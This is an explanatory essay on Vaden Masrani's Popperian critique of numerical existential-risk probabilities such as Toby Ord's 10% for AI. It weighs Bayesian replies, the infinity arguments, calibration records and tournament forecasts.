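# Vaden Masrani's Popperian objection to numerical probabilities of existential risk

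## Masrani's position and the numbers it disputes

Vaden Masrani is a machine-learning researcher and podcaster who argues that most numerical probabilities of existential catastrophe are arbitrary. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. People who study such risks often put a number on them, such as a 10% chance from artificial intelligence this century or 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In discussions of AI, the number is called p(doom), a person's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Masrani holds that when no data constrain such a number, it reflects its author's feelings, and that nobody should compare it with the risk of an asteroid strike, which astronomers can estimate from counts and physics.

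Masrani's objection draws on the critical rationalism of Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and then try to refute them. It also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who has popularized Popper's ideas. Most of Masrani's opponents accept some form of Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief comes in numerical degrees that obey the rules of probability and change with new evidence.

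### From the letters to the debate

Masrani did a doctorate in a Bayesian machine-learning group and read Popper in the evenings. The research was on variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate exactly, and deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. As the Covid pandemic began, Masrani and Ben Chugg, an old friend from Calgary with a background in mathematics and computer science, started the podcast *Increments* to keep arguing with each other. Chugg came from effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good, and in the early episodes they mostly argue about it.

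In 2020 Masrani also exchanged letters with a correspondent called Mauricio, who defended the way effective altruists use probabilities. *Probabilities Without Measurements*, the second piece in a series of seven, sets out Masrani's basic worry that a Bayesian who has no dataset can use a belief instead and carry on calculating. Masrani's example was the 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk.

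Late that year Masrani published *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay criticising a working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The paper defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a donor, Shivani, with $10,000 to give. They assume that $1 billion of grants could cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that the benefit scales with the money. Shivani's gift is one part in 100,000 of that sum, so it lowers the probability by one in ten billion. With a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) future lives at stake, the gift saves 100,000 lives in expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The same $10,000 would save roughly three lives if given to malaria prevention, at about $3,500 a life.

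Masrani objects to the comparison because the figure of three lives is based on careful fieldwork, whereas nobody measured anything to get the 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill present their inputs as suppositions, so accusing them of passing off guesses as measurements is a little harsh. But the answer is very sensitive to those suppositions. In a companion example about preventing a repressive world government, Shivani's money saves 100 lives in expectation. With ten trillion future people instead of a quadrillion, it would save one, and the malaria charity would save more.

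Three follow-ups appeared in 2021. In *The Credence Assumption*, an essay from that year, Masrani disputes the premises of Cox's theorem, which Bayesians cite to show that numerical degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. In November 2024, Masrani and Chugg debated Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and defends the Bayesian side, for nearly three hours. Chugg and Masrani estimated afterwards that they had covered about half of the first subject, epistemology, and promised a second part.

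### Two things called probability

A credence, or subjective probability, is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A data-based probability, which Masrani sometimes calls an objective probability, comes from counts, measurements or a tested physical model. The two are easy to confuse because they follow the same arithmetic.

Bayes' theorem is part of that arithmetic. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it gives the probability of H once E is known:

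P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have a disease, and that a test detects 9 of those 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 who test positive, 9 are ill, so someone who tests positive has a 1 in 12 chance of having the disease. Masrani does not dispute this calculation, in which every input is a count.

The same formula can be applied to beliefs. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe and another with 0.1%. Both read an alarming research result and agree that it is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person moves to about 18% and the second to about 0.2%. Both have followed the theorem exactly, but they still differ by a factor of about ninety because the theorem determines how they update, not where they start. A long run of such evidence would bring their credences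 closer together if they agreed on how to read each item, but a catastrophe that can happen only once provides no run of outcomes.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, the fourth piece in the exchange with Mauricio, Masrani denies being a frequentist, someone who defines probability as long-run frequency. Masrani grants that Bayesian methods are better in many ways, because they combine several sources of information and let a researcher use knowledge that isn't in the dataset. But Masrani adds that anyone who builds such a system ends up needing real or simulated data somewhere. Masrani sums up the position as "I'm all for bayesian statistics, but not bayesian epistemology", where Bayesian statistics means fitting models to data with Bayes' theorem. In the 2024 debate, Masrani suggested writing the two kinds of probability with different subscripts so that nobody could compare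 them by accident.

A number can meet this standard even if it involves a good deal of judgement, as long as data constrain it somehow. Masrani doesn't say how much constraint is enough, so it is unclear whether the standard admits those of Ord's figures that data constrain only partly.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years. These are the rows that matter most here:

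| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total from all sources | 1 in 6 |

AI contributes the most to the total. If the risks are independent, removing AI from the full table lowers the total from 1 in 6 to roughly 1 in 11. The third row is the oddest from a Popperian standpoint because it gives a probability for dangers that nobody has yet described.

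The speakers in the 2024 debate quoted the table from memory and got parts of it wrong. Masrani put the volcanic risk at 1 in a million, which is Ord's figure for asteroids. That would make AI a hundred thousand times as dangerous as supervolcanoes, rather than a thousand times as on Ord's actual numbers. Shapira, who admitted to oversimplifying, put Ord's nuclear figure at around 10%, which is a hundred times too high. Chugg described the 1 in 6 as the chance that humans die out by the end of the century, but Ord also counts collapses and dystopias from which humanity never recovers, and the period is a hundred years from the time of writing. These errors don't affect Masrani's objection of principle, though the volcano error exaggerates the contrast.

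Ord bases his estimate of natural risk on humanity's track record, as he explains in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. So the natural risk must be far lower, and Ord thinks the record by itself shows it to be below about 1 in 2,000 per century. His final estimate for all natural risks together is 1 in 10,000.

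This is the kind of reasoning Masrani accepts, or close to it, though it still requires some judgment. Geologists can count eruptions, but no eruption on record has ended humanity, so someone has to judge how likely a very large one would be to do so.

There is no past record from which to estimate the risk from AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 10% is the product of a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. In the book Ord takes the 50%, "very roughly", from the overall view of the expert community. The 20% is his own judgement of the arguments. Masrani objects to the appeal to expert opinion, complaining that one could defend any number in this way.

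Ord warns readers not to take the numbers as precise or completely objective, since they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. The caption to the table adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. Ord also remarks that a sceptic who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 would not be so far away, because a risk of either size would be a key global priority. Ord has therefore already conceded much of Masrani's attack on false precision. But Masrani objects most to the table itself, which lists AI and asteroids in one column under one heading, and the caveats don't change that. Masrani also thinks Ord made matters worse by repeating the figures on podcasts with very large audiences.

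Ord returned to the estimates four years later in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024. He judged that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. On AI, he thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects, racing between the largest technology companies made things worse, and new interest from governments made them better. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". That is a reasonable answer, but it shows how coarse the scale is. A war in Europe between a nuclear power and a neighbour armed by the United States, together with the likely end of the last major US–Russian arms treaty, was not enough to change the nuclear estimate of 1 in 1,000.

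### What Masrani will and won't say

Shapira asks every guest for a p(doom). Chugg declined because any number would change from day to day and rest on a hunch not worth betting on. Masrani said he had "a deontological principle" against putting numbers on beliefs, meaning a rule to keep whatever the consequences. Shapira then widened the question, asking whether the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years was more than one in a million. Masrani replied that "numbers are meaningless."

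Masrani's position over the following hours was milder. A few minutes later, Masrani called such a number "next to meaningless" and said one should ask for the reasons behind it. Masrani was also happy to report strength of belief, even on a ten-point scale like those doctors and survey-writers use. The principle therefore allows numbers on beliefs but forbids calling them probabilities, because people then multiply them together and compare them with counts of asteroids. For the same reason, Masrani is suspicious of surveys that offer AI researchers a slider from 1 to 100, and expects the answers to be presented later as probabilities.

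Masrani accepts that some situations are more dangerous than others. When Shapira asked whether the coming century felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, Masrani said solid, and agreed that the answer would have been different on the worst night of the Cuban missile crisis. His objection also doesn't imply that people should ignore risks they can't quantify. Chugg, who is worried about nuclear war, imagined two analysts who put its chance at 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. They would ask each other why and end up discussing arsenals, incentives and mobilisation. Chugg and Masrani want to have that discussion without starting or ending it with a number.

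Masrani's tone on AI has changed a great deal. In the 2020 letters, Masrani expressed concern about the risks of unaligned AI and wrote that "we need to act". Masrani gave a Popperian reason for this. The first decision had been to do nothing, but Masrani thought it had been successfully criticised by the blogger Scott Alexander, among others, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise both Bayesian rationality and the fear of superintelligent AI. Spending time and money on the problem was the option that best survived criticism. By 2024 Masrani was grouping AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse and describing talk of superintelligence as science fiction, but still thought autonomous weapons and face recognition were worth worrying about.

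The objection to probabilities can't explain this shift, because Masrani held it on both occasions. It rules out knowing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero as much as it rules out knowing that the chance is 1 in 10, so the comparison with the Rapture needs a separate argument about what AI systems can and can't do. Masrani partly acknowledged this by admitting to not having read all of Yudkowsky and asking Shapira to go through the case for doom from the first step.

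## Two arguments that the human future has no probability distribution

Masrani has two arguments that would each show, if correct, that an AI catastrophe has no probability for Ord to estimate. This is a stronger claim than that Ord's 10% is badly supported. One argument comes from Popper and relies on the growth of knowledge. The other comes from the mathematics of infinite sets.

### Popper's argument

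Popper gives the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was his name for the view that social science should predict the course of history, and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was a leading example, and Popper had believed in it for a time. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in full. Its core is three statements:

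1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper infers that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

Hardly anyone denies that knowledge shapes history. The decisive step, according to Popper, is the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. He thought this claim was convincing in itself, since people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. Masrani supports it with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The first person invents the wheel by describing its rim, spokes and hub in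 reply.

The example shows only that nobody can describe a radically new idea before anyone has had it, and Popper needs a broader claim. The Stone Age prophet could still have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. In the discussion under Masrani's forum post *A case against strong longtermism*, Masrani accepts a similar distinction, that one can say physicists will someday unify quantum mechanics and general relativity without being able to say what the theory is. A forecast of AI catastrophe looks more like the forecast about the stones. The forecaster predicts that people will learn to build very powerful systems and won't learn in time to control them, but doesn't have to know how anyone would do either.

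Popper's formal proof is in a later book, *The Open Universe*, where he credits the idea to a conversation with Alan Turing around 1950. In a reader's reconstruction from the same forum discussion, two identical predicting machines, Tell and Told, start in the same state. Tell has to predict what state Told will be in at a later time, including whatever answer Told has printed by then. Because the machines are identical, they finish together. But Tell's answer has to contain a description of Told's answer, and that description can't be shorter than Told's answer. Longer answers take longer to print, so Tell finishes after Told, which is a contradiction. A machine therefore can't predict the growth of its own knowledge before that growth happens.

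The reader had doubts about the proof, which concerns exact, deterministic predictions and doesn't seem to exclude partial forecasts of some feature of the world. Popper's own conclusion is also weaker than the third statement suggests. He says the argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions.

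### From prediction to probability

In the 2020 letters, Masrani applies Popper's argument to probabilities, which are absent from Popper's three statements. He accepts conditional predictions, meaning predictions that one thing will follow if another happens. But he takes Popper to have ruled out unconditional predictions, and he extends the ban to claims of the form "X has a Y% chance of happening", such as Ord's 10%. He argues that giving such a chance requires a distribution over an unknown set of events.

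Deutsch had taken this step before him in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which separates prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes Deutsch's key line, that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where the creation of new knowledge will affect events. Deutsch contrasts this with Russian roulette, where a player doesn't know whether the gun will fire but can work out the odds from the known numbers of chambers and bullets.

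Zender's example of a prophecy is from 1894, when the physicist Albert Michelson said there was only an "exceedingly remote" possibility that new discoveries would supplant the established laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics arrived within a few years. Michelson's remark was a probability judgement about future knowledge, and its failure shows that he was badly overconfident. A colleague who had thought such an upheaval quite likely would have done better, which is hard to explain if no judgement of likelihood was possible.

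Deutsch also holds that prophecies are biased towards bad outcomes, according to a summary of one of his talks, *david deutsch on how to think about the future*. This is presumably because a forecaster can foresee a problem but not a solution that nobody has thought of. Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, is the standard example. The bias is a good reason to distrust gloomy forecasts, but it is in tension with a ban on probabilities, because someone who knows the direction of the errors has a reason to lower their estimate rather than refuse to give one.

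Mauricio objected to the added step. He wrote that people can't foresee most of what will happen but aren't completely clueless, and that ruling out definite predictions doesn't rule out probabilistic ones. Masrani conceded that he had explained it badly, and limited the ban to forecasts that causally depend on future knowledge. The ban still covers forecasts of superintelligent AI and Malthus's forecast of famine, but not forecasts of volcanic eruptions or the return of Halley's comet, which will presumably happen whether or not anyone learns more about them.

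In support, Masrani cites a footnote in *The Precipice* where Ord says that new knowledge can reduce a risk to zero. For example, a lift with a frayed cable is a risk until someone inspects the cable and finds it sound. This doesn't help Masrani's argument much, because it was reasonable before the inspection to think the lift might fall, and Bayesians expect credences to change as people learn more.

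The limit also divides the risks in Ord's table less clearly than Masrani suggests. An asteroid's natural path doesn't depend on what people discover, but whether it ends humanity does, because people may learn to deflect it or to survive the winter that follows an impact. If any dependence on future knowledge ruled out a probability, it would also rule out Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids.

A commenter on the forum offered a counterexample in which future knowledge does have a probability. Before tossing a coin, I can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute I will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that someone will have knowledge, not what the knowledge will be. As another comment pointed out, this reply fails because I would expect to know the result in a minute whatever the odds were, so by giving odds I am also saying something about what I will learn.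 With a coin, everyone can list the two things they might learn, and people have tossed a great many coins. Masrani can fairly say that nobody has either advantage with inventions, but this is an appeal to missing data, which was his original complaint about the numbers.

Another reason Masrani treats AI differently from coins is that the future happens only once. A war between North and South Korea that kills more than a thousand people either will or won't happen in the next ten years, and he says the objective probability of such a single event is undefined because there is nothing to measure. The next toss of a coin also happens only once, but it gets a data-based probability because people class it with other tosses. They can disagree about how to class a war or a new technology.

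### Why climate policy escapes

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why the same argument doesn't count against climate policy. The harm that warming does by 2100 will depend on many things nobody knows yet, including future batteries, carbon capture, geoengineering and politics, but few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Daniel thought that forecasting AI was harder than forecasting the climate but not a different kind of problem, since people can project present trends in both cases. For example, if computing keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, people can calculate when a machine with the computing power of a brain will cost a given sum.

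Masrani replied that climate science has laws, whereas AI forecasting has only trends. A law of physics holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in mid-2061, but a trend can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty. Popper called confusing trends with laws the central mistake of historicism, because it turns a conditional prediction into an unconditional prophecy.

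Masrani says the revised version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper makes the same mistake six times instead of once. It replaces the assumption of a quadrillion future lives with six scenarios ranging from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup> lives, each obtained by multiplying a number of centuries by a number of lives per century. His objection seems too quick, because a scenario is only a conditional claim. But Greaves and MacAskill then attach credences to the scenarios, and no law supports those credences.

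The appeal to laws defends only part of the climate science Daniel was asking about. Physics supports the conditional prediction that the planet will warm if carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, but it doesn't settle how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2080. Masrani more or less accepts this. In an appendix, he follows the forecaster Nate Silver and describes many climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead as basically meaningless. Silver cites a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years out. A government can still choose between climate policies, because it mostly needs to know what would happen under each.

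One of the two factors behind Ord's 10% is also conditional. It is the 20% chance that people lose control if they build something more intelligent than themselves. But whether they keep control depends on what they will have learned about control by then, which the condition doesn't specify. Climate scientists can assume a level of emissions and use physics to work out most of what follows, whereas there is no tested theory for doing this with AI. Masrani is right to ask what the corresponding laws would be.

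### The exchange with Brett Hall

Late in 2023, Masrani defended prediction against Brett Hall, a fellow admirer of Deutsch who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas. Hall had claimed on Twitter that all predictions involving people are prophecies. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani answers that people make such predictions all the time. For example, a tenant who stops paying rent can predict that the landlord will be upset. Masrani points out that Popper's conclusion concerns "the future course of human history", not everything that people do. Popper also wanted governments to test policies by comparing the results with what they expected, which requires making predictions.

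Masrani's main example was Javier Milei, an economist who had just won the Argentine presidency. Milei had written that if the government lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would climb to 150%, or to around 450% in a bad case. Masrani considers this a legitimate prediction because its outcome, conditions and period are specific enough for people to check. Milei has also forecast, without giving a date, an economic singularity in which technology brings such abundance that scarcity stops mattering. Masrani thinks that forecast is of the kind Popper ruled out.

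This distinction is sensible, but Masrani had drawn it slightly differently before. In 2021 he gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) That claim has a date, and people could check it once they agreed on a definition. Ord's estimates also cover a stated period, the next hundred years. Both lack an "if" clause, and a Popperian would also object that no single outcome could refute a 10% chance.

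Masrani also predicts in the post that Hall will either rebut the argument or publicly change his mind, and hopes the exchange will create a little knowledge in the meantime. So he doesn't think that new knowledge always spoils a forecast. Whether it does depends on how much it could change the outcome, which is a matter of degree, as Daniel had said. A century of discoveries about AI could change the outcome enormously, which makes any probability assigned to it fragile but doesn't show that there can't be one.

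### Infinitely many futures

Masrani first made the argument from infinity in his 2020 essay against strong longtermism, where he directed it at the expected number of future people. For every whole number, there is a possible future in which someone shouts that number, so there are infinitely many possible futures. Masrani concluded that expected values over them are undefined. Chugg, defending the essay on the forum, said that the set of futures lacks the structure needed for a well-defined probability measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes.

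As mathematics this is wrong. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The first head could come on any toss, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and the probability that it comes on toss *n* is 1/2<sup>n</sup>. These probabilities add up to 1:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

The expected number of tosses is also perfectly well defined:

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

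Daniel gave the example of a radioactive atom, which could decay at any of infinitely many moments. Physicists have good reasons for using one particular distribution, the exponential, to calculate how likely it is to decay in the next ten minutes.

A commenter asked whether Masrani meant that no distribution over futures exists or that nobody has a way of choosing the right one. Masrani said he meant that nobody can choose, and that this was why the lack of data mattered so much. But then infinity isn't the problem, because even a coin, with only two sides, has infinitely many possible distributions, one for every possible bias. People choose between those by looking at the coin or tossing it.

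A forecaster also doesn't need a distribution over every detail of the future. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested dividing all possible futures into those in which humanity goes extinct before 2100 and those in which it doesn't. If one group has probability *p*, the other has 1 − *p*, and that is a complete distribution. A future in which someone shouts a number belongs to one group or the other, whatever the number is. Futures can be divided the same way for Ord's broader category of existential catastrophe. The division doesn't determine *p*, but it answers Chugg's complaint that nobody can write out all the possible futures, just as we can assign probabilities to the faces of a die without writing out all the ways it might tumble.

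Thornley and Daniel both thought that the argument would also rule out everyday probabilities. A housemate could shout any number while a die is in the air, or during a Christmas party. If that made probabilities impossible, nobody could say that a die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on 1, or estimate how many guests will come. Thornley also asked whether it is better to bet that next year's population will be at least 7 billion or at least 8 billion. A commenter made a good reply in Masrani's defense, that the 7 billion bet wins whenever the other does, so one can prefer it without using probabilities.

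Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtermist with a background in pure mathematics, said that the argument also proves too little. If the universe were finite in space and time, the technical problem would disappear, but Masrani would presumably still object to longtermism. Masrani replied that physical limits apply later, when one assigns impossible futures a probability of zero. But a speaker can say only finitely many digits before a finite universe ends, so Masrani's own procedure would assign zero to all but finitely many of the shouted numbers.

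In Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, he brings in a better example, the Pasadena game. A fair coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2<sup>n</sup>/*n* dollars when *n* is odd and loses the same amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. They add up to about 0.35 if one takes two negative terms after each positive one, and other orders can give any total. Since no order is the right one, the game has no expected value. Someone who gives even a tiny probability to playing the game after ordering pizza also can't assign an expected value to ordering pizza, and so can't compare it with ordering Chinese food.

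The probabilities in the Pasadena game are still the ordinary 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and only the payoffs cause the problem. A commenter on *Proving too much*, a 2021 forum post, made the same point about the future, arguing that futures with infinite or undefined value break the calculation, however many futures there are. In one of Masrani's own examples, a war over blueberries in the distant future causes infinite suffering. Any nonzero credence in that war, however small, makes the expected suffering infinite.

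Some longtermists take this problem seriously. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence supports a distribution over the value of humanity's future that resembles the Pasadena game, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to defend longtermism against the problem. If Wilkinson is right about the evidence, Masrani was right that sums like the one for Shivani's $10,000 have no defined answer. But that wouldn't make Ord's 10% undefined, because it is a probability, not an expected value. Wilkinson's argument also relies on a probability distribution over the human future, which Masrani says nobody can justify.

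Masrani replies, about dice and party guests, that a probability is a tool. People give a die a 1 in 6 chance of landing on 4 because that number is useful, and they might use other numbers if the die were going to drop into sand. Masrani thinks the Pasadena game refutes only those Bayesians who say that everyone must have a credence in everything, because those Bayesians can't ignore the game. Everyone else can assume that they won't be playing it.

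Masrani admits that longtermists may assume that too, and may also assume some distribution over futures. But then they have to show that their assumptions are better than other people's, which requires data or a physical theory, such as statistical mechanics, that justifies using probabilities. He says they have no data, and he relies on Popper's argument to rule out such a theory. So the argument from infinity depends on the argument from knowledge, which itself needed the lack of data to get from predictions to probabilities. Daniel suggested that critics would do better to ask how people forecast the number of guests at a party, where nearly everyone agrees on the method, and whether anything similar is available for AI.

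## Whether expert estimates and forecasting records rescue the numbers

Even if the human future can have a probability distribution, Ord still needs a reason to put the AI risk at 10% rather than 0.1% or 60%. He starts by appealing to expert opinion, and Masrani parodies the appeal. Ord had put the chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task this century at one in two. Masrani imagines replying, as a fellow expert who has surveyed the literature, that the chance is 0.00001%. Then someone in the audience, who claims to be more expert than either, shouts that it is "over three orders of magnitude greater than 1/2", which is impossible because that would be more than 500 and no probability can exceed 1. Masrani's point is that nobody learns anything from such an exchange.

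The parody is a little unfair. Ord reports the overall view of a community, which anyone can check with a survey, and one eccentric answering 0.00001% would hardly move the median. The heckler's figure also breaks the rules of probability, so we can reject it without any data. But those rules allow any number from 0 to 1, and a survey shows only what experts think, not whether they are any good at forecasting AI.

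Mauricio answered that we can choose experts by their record. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring predictions, found that experts who consider many perspectives do better than chance, while those who "know one big thing" tend to do worse. Masrani replied that half of the United States regards Tucker Carlson as an expert and the other half Rachel Maddow, and that people collect data to support whichever they already trust. I think this reply is weak where forecasts have been scored, because both sets of viewers would have to count the same hits and misses, but much stronger where there is nothing to score.

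Another reply is that a number can be uncertain without being arbitrary. A reader of one of Chugg's essays argued that an estimate can be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still be better than a wildly different one, and that people who share their reasons should be able to bring their estimates closer together. Chugg accepted that a guess of between a billion and a thousand quadrillion future people is probably better than a guess of 1,000. So some guesses are worse than others, even without a dataset. On AI, though, he said there was no basis for choosing between his credence and the reader's, and the reader conceded the point.

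### Asteroids and AI on one scale

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how the asteroid estimate works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Nuclear test data and some physics then give the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

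Projections of brain-level computing power for AI, like the one Daniel mentioned, rest on far less certain assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control. People have also looked for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. The candidates include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any information about the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

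They add that this is a matter of degree. Coin tosses are at one end. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. A Greek exit from the euro is harder to place, since one could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. AI catastrophe is further from the coin toss than any of these. If they are right, Masrani's two kinds of probability are the ends of a range, and both can go on one scale as long as the reader can see how reliable each is. Ord's table doesn't show this well, because its caption gives every row the same margin of error, a factor of three. The figure for AI therefore looks as secure as the one for asteroids.

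### What a calibration record measures

Mauricio's best evidence came from forecasters who put numbers on unprecedented events and did well. Masrani took up the predictions that Scott Alexander made for 2019:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 60% | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 70% | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| 80% | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| 90% | 17 | 16 | 94% |
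| 95% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Alexander's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Masrani accepts that we can trust Alexander when he says he is confident, but argues that the scores measure Alexander rather than the future. We could have learned the same thing without waiting a year by asking him a few hundred pub-quiz questions about history and geography.

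Masrani is right that calibration belongs to a forecaster, but it also depends on the questions. Someone could be well calibrated on capital cities and wildly overconfident about elections, so the quiz wouldn't have been a full substitute. Masrani also seems not to notice how much he concedes when he says that the objective probabilities in this case come from all the other times Alexander was X% confident. If so, Alexander's next 70% forecast on a similar question is based on a frequency, and it meets Masrani's own demand that data constrain the number somehow.

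Ord's 10% has no such backing, and waiting for the outcome would provide very little. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, that result had a 90% chance if the forecast was right and a 99% chance if the true figure was 1%, so it barely favours either. If a forecaster gives a hundred independent events a 10% chance each and is right, the number that happen will fall between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, four or more would happen less than 2% of the time, and if it were 30%, 16 or fewer would happen about 0.1% of the time.

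Even Alexander's rows contain few predictions by this standard. Someone whose real hit rate was 50% would get at least 12 out of 17 right about 7% of the time.

### Short horizons and easy questions

In the 2024 debate, Shapira offered a much larger sample from Manifold, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In Manifold's review of its past markets, events priced at 70% had happened about 68% of the time. Shapira took this as evidence that people can put good probabilities on one-off events without a statistical model.

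Citing a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Masrani replied that the good calibration held only for horizons of less than five years, and perhaps only one year. He also said that it depended on the questions, since anyone can predict that there will be a lot of flights next Christmas. Shapira answered that the markets covered hard questions too, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and called Masrani's point about horizons a huge concession.

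It is a concession, because even a year ahead, wars and elections depend on what people decide and learn. But it doesn't help with a forecast for the century.

The complaint about easy questions is also partly right. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular day. Alexander similarly says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. He solves this by comparing forecasters on the same questions.

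Chugg addressed this using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Chugg said that superforecasters, the people who did best in Tetlock's tournaments, typically score about 0.2, which he translated as picking the right side 60 to 65% of the time. A calibrated forecaster with that score could be right anywhere from 60% to 72% of the time, depending on how their confidence varies across forecasts. He thought the superforecasters' scores showed how hard it is to predict the future, even for serious forecasters. He also cited a review that reduced their reported 30% advantage over expert pundits to about 10% and found that the remaining advantage wasn't statistically significant.

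Masrani then asked how the markets price doom. Shapira said those prices mean little, because a trader who correctly bets on the end of the world can't collect. Masrani accused him of trusting markets only when their prices agreed with his views. That was unfair, since Shapira had a good reason based on how such bets pay out, but the same reason means that no market's record can support his own p(doom).

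Masrani cited Tetlock for the view that forecasting more than ten years ahead is futile. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They also propose better methods, and Tetlock and Karger helped run a tournament that year.

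### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. They worked alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

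| AI risk and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

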